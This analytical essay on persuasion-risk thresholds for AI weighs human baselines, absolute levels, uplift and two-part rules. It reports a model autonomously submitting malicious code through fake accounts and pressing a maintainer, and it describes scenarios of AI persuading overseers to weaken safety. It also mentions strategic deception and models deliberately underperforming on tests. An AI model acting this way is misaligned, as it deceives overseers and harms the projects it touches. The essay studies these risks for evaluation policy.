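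Google DeepMind came closest to including a human standard for this kind of deception. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company argues that a model would need "top human-level stealth" and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm by sabotage. The model solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges, and the company concluded that it had not reached that level. However, external testers found a substantial propensity for strategic deception in some limited circumstances. The company gives no human scores for the stealth challenges, so readers cannot tell how far Gemini 3 Pro was from a top human.

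## Arguments for absolute thresholds and for thresholds relative to skilled humans

Comparing a model with skilled humans shows whether it persuades better than they do, but not how many people it could reach. An absolute threshold, set at a fixed level of harm, could account for reach, but nobody knows which laboratory result corresponds to that level. Rules that combine the two kinds of threshold solve part of the problem, though they suit decisions about releasing a model better than decisions about halting its training.

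### The case for a human comparison

Societies have long experience of skilled persuaders. Courts hear lawyers from both sides, elections have rival campaigns, and many countries let customers cancel purchases a salesperson pressured them into. If a model is no more persuasive than a good lawyer or canvasser, these safeguards might handle it about as well as they handle people. They have never had to deal with a persuader clearly better than any skilled human, so that is a natural threshold for requiring action.

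But these arrangements work partly because skilled persuaders are scarce and expensive. A cap on campaign spending, for instance, limits persuasion only while persuasion costs money. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if both sides of a contest use AI, its suppliers gain leverage because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Human debaters and canvassers don't have that control over both sides.

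A human comparison is also easy to understand, though less so once the test conditions are specified. A legislator can immediately grasp "more persuasive than a champion debater", while "a ten-point shift against a neutral control" takes some explaining. But AI beat champion debaters when it worked at its own speed and tied with them when it worked at theirs, so whether it meets the threshold could depend on the speed used in the test. A rule that specifies such conditions is about as hard to explain as the ten-point shift.

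The best technical argument is that a human comparison removes the effect of the control group. Suppose an AI shifts opinion by 12 points and a person by 8, compared with people who chatted about something neutral. If the control group instead reads a leaflet that shifts opinion by 3 points, the two effects fall to 9 and 5, but the AI's lead is still 4 points. (A multiple doesn't have this advantage, since the AI goes from 1.5 times as persuasive as the person to 1.8 times.)

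*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests without a human comparison can't show whether chatbots threaten democracy more than existing campaign tactics do. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign adverts.

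However, the AI's lead over humans measures what it adds only if a person would otherwise have done the persuading. A chatbot that moves a voter by 12 points adds 4 if it replaces a canvasser who would have moved the voter by 8, but it adds all 12 if no canvasser would have called. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question how often AI replaces human persuasion and how often it adds to it.

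### A system no better than a canvasser

Copies of one AI system can hold far more conversations than any person. The canvassers in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had typically each held about 10,000 in their careers. A thousand copies of a chatbot, each holding 14-minute conversations back to back, would complete about 103,000 a day and pass 10,000 in under two and a half hours.

To see how much this matters, imagine a country with 10 million voters, a campaign with $1 million to spend, and an AI exactly as persuasive as a professional canvasser. The example assumes that:

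- every conversation lasts 14 minutes and moves the voter by 6.9 points, the canvassers' average in the study
- nobody has more than one conversation, and voters don't pass the effect on to others
- a canvasser costs $20 an hour and talks without a break, which comes to $4.67 per conversation
- the AI costs $0.05 per conversation, as it did for Chen and colleagues
- finding someone willing to talk costs $3.63, which is what Chen and colleagues paid for adverts on Meta's platforms ($199.74 for 55 conversations)
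- the other side does nothing

| Persuader | Cost per conversation | Conversations | Total cost | Average shift across all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassers who find voters through adverts | $8.30 | about 120,000 | $1 million | 0.08 points |
| AI that finds voters through adverts | $3.68 | about 272,000 | $1 million | 0.19 points |
| AI that 5 million voters already use | $0.05 | 5 million | $250,000 | 3.45 points |

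This AI would not meet a threshold of "more persuasive than a professional canvasser" in any row. Yet in the last row it moves national opinion about 40 times as far as the canvassers do, for a quarter of the money. Matching its effect would take about 730 people talking for 1,600 hours each and cost about $23 million. A rich campaign could afford that, so the AI's advantage is mostly that it costs less.

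In the second row, where both sides must pay to find listeners, the AI's total effect is only 2.3 times the canvassers'. When Chen and colleagues offered $1 for talking to a chatbot, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert (0.9%) sent at least two messages. The last row avoids the need to recruit listeners, but it requires control over a popular chatbot, which its developer has and an ordinary campaign doesn't. The effect would probably also fade. Only about 5% of the human persuaders' effect in the contest remained after several months, and at that rate the 3.45 points would fall to about 0.2.

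Even the AI's price advantage is uncertain. The estimate by Chen and colleagues of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, against $100 for video adverts, treats the two unequally. For the adverts, they assumed that only 1% of the effect in their survey would survive in real life, the lowest guess among 12 experts they asked, but for the chatbot they assumed that all of it would. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. (They chose the low figure to be conservative about the human side.)

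The volume argument is also a weak reason to halt training. Volume depends on how a company deploys a model, and the chatbots already on sale operate at high volume. If the danger is canvasser-level persuasion at scale, stopping the next training run wouldn't remove it, but limiting political use might. Raman and colleagues similarly think strict ability thresholds could justify stalling development for weapons risks, where good measures of ability may exist, but for misinformation they expect limits on some uses instead.

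The number of conversations an AI can hold matters much less when the target is one person with unusual power. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes scenarios in which an AI talks a chief executive into relaxing safety standards or a security analyst into suppressing an alert. It also cites a real attempt from July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model submitted the code from one fake account, endorsed it from another and emailed the project's maintainer to press for approval. The attack failed because people were vigilant. For threats like this, comparing the AI with skilled human con artists makes more sense than counting conversations, because one success could be enough.

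### How the human baseline moves

Human performance depends on pay, practice and tools. In the contest, tournament winners did 2.5 points better than randomly chosen laypeople from the same pool of online workers. But the winners also had twice the hourly pay, larger prizes, four days' notice and about three hours of practice, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from talent. A developer could therefore raise the baseline by providing all of these advantages, or make its model look more dangerous by providing none.

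A human baseline is also harder to interpret when the people had help from AI. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build other AI systems, the two people who attempted each task could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The AI did worse than the better of the two on most tasks, but that doesn't show how it compares with people working alone. *TasteVal* gave its human experts and the AI the same coding assistant, but barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, the skills the test was meant to measure.

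If a persuasion baseline allowed AI help, it would rise with every new model. Suppose debaters using last year's AI shift opinion by 13 points, and this year's AI shifts it by 14 on its own. The new AI leads by only 1 point, although it may be far more persuasive than any unaided person. Raman and colleagues warn about this problem when developers compare new models with existing ones. A policy can avoid it by using unaided people as the baseline, but they will become less typical as more campaigns adopt AI.

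The choice of human comparison group can also determine in advance whether a model crosses the threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that setting limits beforehand stops companies from deciding, once they have the results, that whatever they found is acceptable. For persuasion by text, it is partly too late to do this, because anyone who now proposes "better than laypeople" or "better than debaters at equal speed" already knows whether current models meet that standard. For voice and video, policymakers could still choose the group before anyone has run a comparable contest.

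### The case for a fixed level

Supporters of absolute thresholds want action to depend on harm. Koessler and colleagues describe how other industries do this. UK nuclear regulation, for example, treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, regardless of whether a person could cause the same accident.

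Koessler and colleagues also recommend stating any added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, an AI that doubles a scam's success rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000 adds one victim per 1,000 people, while one that raises it from 300 to 400 in 1,000 adds 100.

A fixed threshold, such as ten points, also stays the same when debaters improve, so developers can plan for it and regulators can use it to compare models from different years.

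The size of a persuasion effect depends on when it is measured. In one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower tuition fees by about 13 percentage points, but five weeks later the effect was about 5 points. The chatbot would meet a ten-point threshold on the day but not at the follow-up. Results also differ by topic and country, so a developer could stay below the threshold by choosing a subject on which people rarely change their minds.

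People may already exceed the fixed level too. In the same experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher describing his students raised support by about as much as the chatbot did. If a ten-point shift marked severe danger, the video would qualify. Few people would call it a catastrophe, even if they agree that harm matters equally whoever causes it, so a ten-point shift in a survey is probably a poor measure of severe harm.

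The largest gap is between laboratory effects and harm. Suppose a government wants to prevent an AI from moving a national vote by 1 point and expects it to reach 30% of voters. The AI would have to move each of those voters by 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3 points on average. How large a laboratory effect that implies depends on how much of the effect survives in real life. The 12 experts consulted by Chen and colleagues gave answers from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%:

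- At 60%, the threshold should be 3.3 ÷ 0.6 = 5.6 points.
- At 14%, it should be 24 points.
- At 1%, it should be 333 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

Those experts were judging video adverts, so their guesses may not hold for chatbots, but better figures would be hard to find. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They recommend using limits on harm, alongside expert judgement, to help set ability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds.

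This uncertainty doesn't favor a human comparison, because nobody knows how much harm follows from a four-point lead over debaters either. Evaluators can apply a relative threshold without knowing this, which makes it more practical but doesn't connect it to harm.

### Uplift: people with AI against people without

Another option is to compare people who have AI with people who don't. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call the difference uplift and recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They divide the result for people with AI by the result for people without it. If canvassers change 10 minds in 100 without AI and 18 with it, the uplift ratio is 1.8. If the AI alone changes 20, the canvassers add nothing to its effect and may reduce it.

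Uplift accounts for volume if researchers measure what a person achieves in a week instead of in one conversation. A fraudster who deceives 2 people a week by hand and 60 with AI has an uplift ratio of 30, even if the AI's messages are no more convincing than the fraudster's own.

The ratio isn't useful when unaided people achieve nothing, because dividing by zero gives infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has made someone capable of something new. This makes sense for making a virus, but less so for persuasion. The human debaters in the GPT-4 trial didn't persuade people on average, so any assistant that helped them change a few minds would have triggered the warning. Researchers could avoid this by reporting the difference as well as the ratio.

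The result also depends on whose uplift evaluators measure. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from a Washington think tank, proposes separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states. These groups start with different resources, and AI supplies only some of what they lack. For example, it can write propaganda for a novice, but it can't supply an audience, which a state broadcaster already has.

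Researchers can't measure uplift when an AI acts on its own. Nobody asked Mythos 5 to deceive the maintainer, so there was no user whose performance they could compare with and without the model.

### Honest and misleading versions of one AI

Levy and colleagues propose a test for that situation. Researchers give people a question they can't answer unaided, for instance because it depends on more documents than they have time to read. Some participants get an AI that uses good reasoning to argue for the right answer. Others get the same model with instructions to argue for a wrong one. The researchers compare the participants' decisions and ask how suspicious they were of the AI. Because both groups get the same model, any difference in the results doesn't come from one version being generally more capable.

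This comparison needs no human persuaders, so evaluators don't have to choose between canvassers and champions as the baseline. It does need a group without AI, because otherwise a more helpful AI would look more dangerous. In the quiz that compared Claude with paid human persuaders, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points over people who worked alone when it argued for right answers, and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Nearly half of that 27.3-point gap came from honest help.

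Questions of opinion are harder because they have no right answer. For these, Levy and colleagues would measure how far a biased AI moves people from their starting view, perhaps over many conversations. They would measure propensity separately, by counting how often a model argues against the right answer without being told to. So far they have tried the method only with language models as judges, not with human participants.

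A threshold based on this test would be absolute, such as a 15-point fall in correct decisions. For judging whether an AI can deceive developers and regulators, it would be more suitable than a comparison with ordinary liars, whom people detect only slightly more often than chance.

### Two-part rules

A policy could also combine a human comparison with a fixed level of effect or reach. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers already do something similar by combining expert-level work with the ability to evade monitoring. For persuasion, a rule might depend on whether a model outperforms elite debaters and whether it will hold more than a million conversations a month. Requiring either condition could cover many more models than requiring both.

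| Model | Beats debaters? | Over a million conversations? | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvasser-level AI in a popular chatbot | No | Yes | No action | Action |
| Debate-beating AI, not yet released | Yes | No | No action | Action |
| Debate-beating AI in a popular chatbot | Yes | Yes | Action | Action |

The "and" rule would allow the canvasser-level AI from the volume example. The "or" rule would apply to every popular chatbot, including ones that persuade hardly anyone. A better rule would impose restrictions if either condition holds and require a halt only if both do.

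Koessler and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in other industries. Above an upper limit, the risk is always unacceptable. Between the upper and lower limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find this middle standard vague, and it would be vaguer for persuasion because nobody has agreed on what counts as a reduction in risk.

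Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a developer can test a model's skill during training but can learn its reach only after release. A rule that includes reach can therefore govern a release or an update to a popular product. Applying it to halt training would mean relying on the developer's forecast of its own audience, which the developer would have reason to keep low.

### What a baseline must specify before a halt

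If governments are to stop a training run because of how a model compares with humans, the developer and any rival state must be able to repeat the test and get the same result. Published reports are a poor basis for repeating it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers should give details of any human baseline or explain why there is none. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against that standard and found noticeable differences. There appears to be no equivalent standard for persuasion.

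The following specification is only an example, but it covers what a usable rule would need.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Human persuaders | Semi-finalists from international debating championships, whom an independent body recruits |
| Pay and preparation | £30 an hour, a bonus for each success and eight hours of paid research |
| Persuadees | A representative sample of adults in each country that has signed the agreement |
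| Topics | Ten, drawn at random from a secret list |
| Medium and tools | Text chat, with notes and web search for the debaters but no AI |
| Time and length | No limit on either side, with a separate result at human speed |
| Margin | The model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its lead is below 3 points |
| Sample size | Large enough that a model that truly ties with the debaters has a 95% chance of passing |
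| Retesting | For every major new model, with new human persuaders every two years |
| Model's ability | Safeguards off, several prompting strategies and extra training for persuasion |

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead recommends a representative sample of adults, because it aims to cover the full range of human ability. Such a sample would suit a rule meant to protect the public from mass-produced persuasion, but a rule that relies on society's experience of skilled persuaders needs people like the debaters.

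The margin puts the burden of proof on the developer, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for safety tests in general. They would replace claims of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, which require evidence that any difference is smaller than a limit set in advance. With a 3-point margin, the AI at human speed in the contest would pass, because its interval ran from −1.7 to 1.6, while the unrestricted AI would fail, because its interval ran from 3.1 to 6.1.

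A 3-point margin with a 95% chance of passing requires a standard error of at most 3 ÷ (1.96 + 1.64) = 0.83 points. The contest's standard error was about 0.77 with 56 elite debaters, so a test of that size would be enough. A 1-point margin would require a standard error of 0.28, which would take nearly eight times as much data, or more than 400 equally skilled debaters. There may not be that many willing to take part.

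Large human studies take months, so retesting can't keep pace with new models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a new model's scores on automated tests to forecast its uplift, and running a human study when the forecast passes a limit. This might work for biology, but the automated tests for persuasion are poor, as Grok 4.20's low score in the codeword game suggests. It might be better to test each new model alongside an older one that has already been compared with humans. If the old model led debaters by 4 points and the new one beats it by 2, the new model's lead over debaters is probably about 6. But the error grows with each successive comparison, so evaluators would still need to test against human persuaders from time to time.

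The hardest evidence to obtain is proof that the model performed at full ability. A model may deliberately do badly in a test, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, or a developer may choose a weak prompt. For some thresholds, Raman and colleagues would ignore a model's safeguards, because users can often bypass them or remove them with further training. For persuasion, the most convincing check would be to train the model on conversations that changed people's minds, but this would also create a more persuasive model than the one under inspection. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because others could use them, with persuasion results attached, for this kind of training. An inspector would therefore need to keep both the data and the resulting model at least as secure as the developer's own systems.
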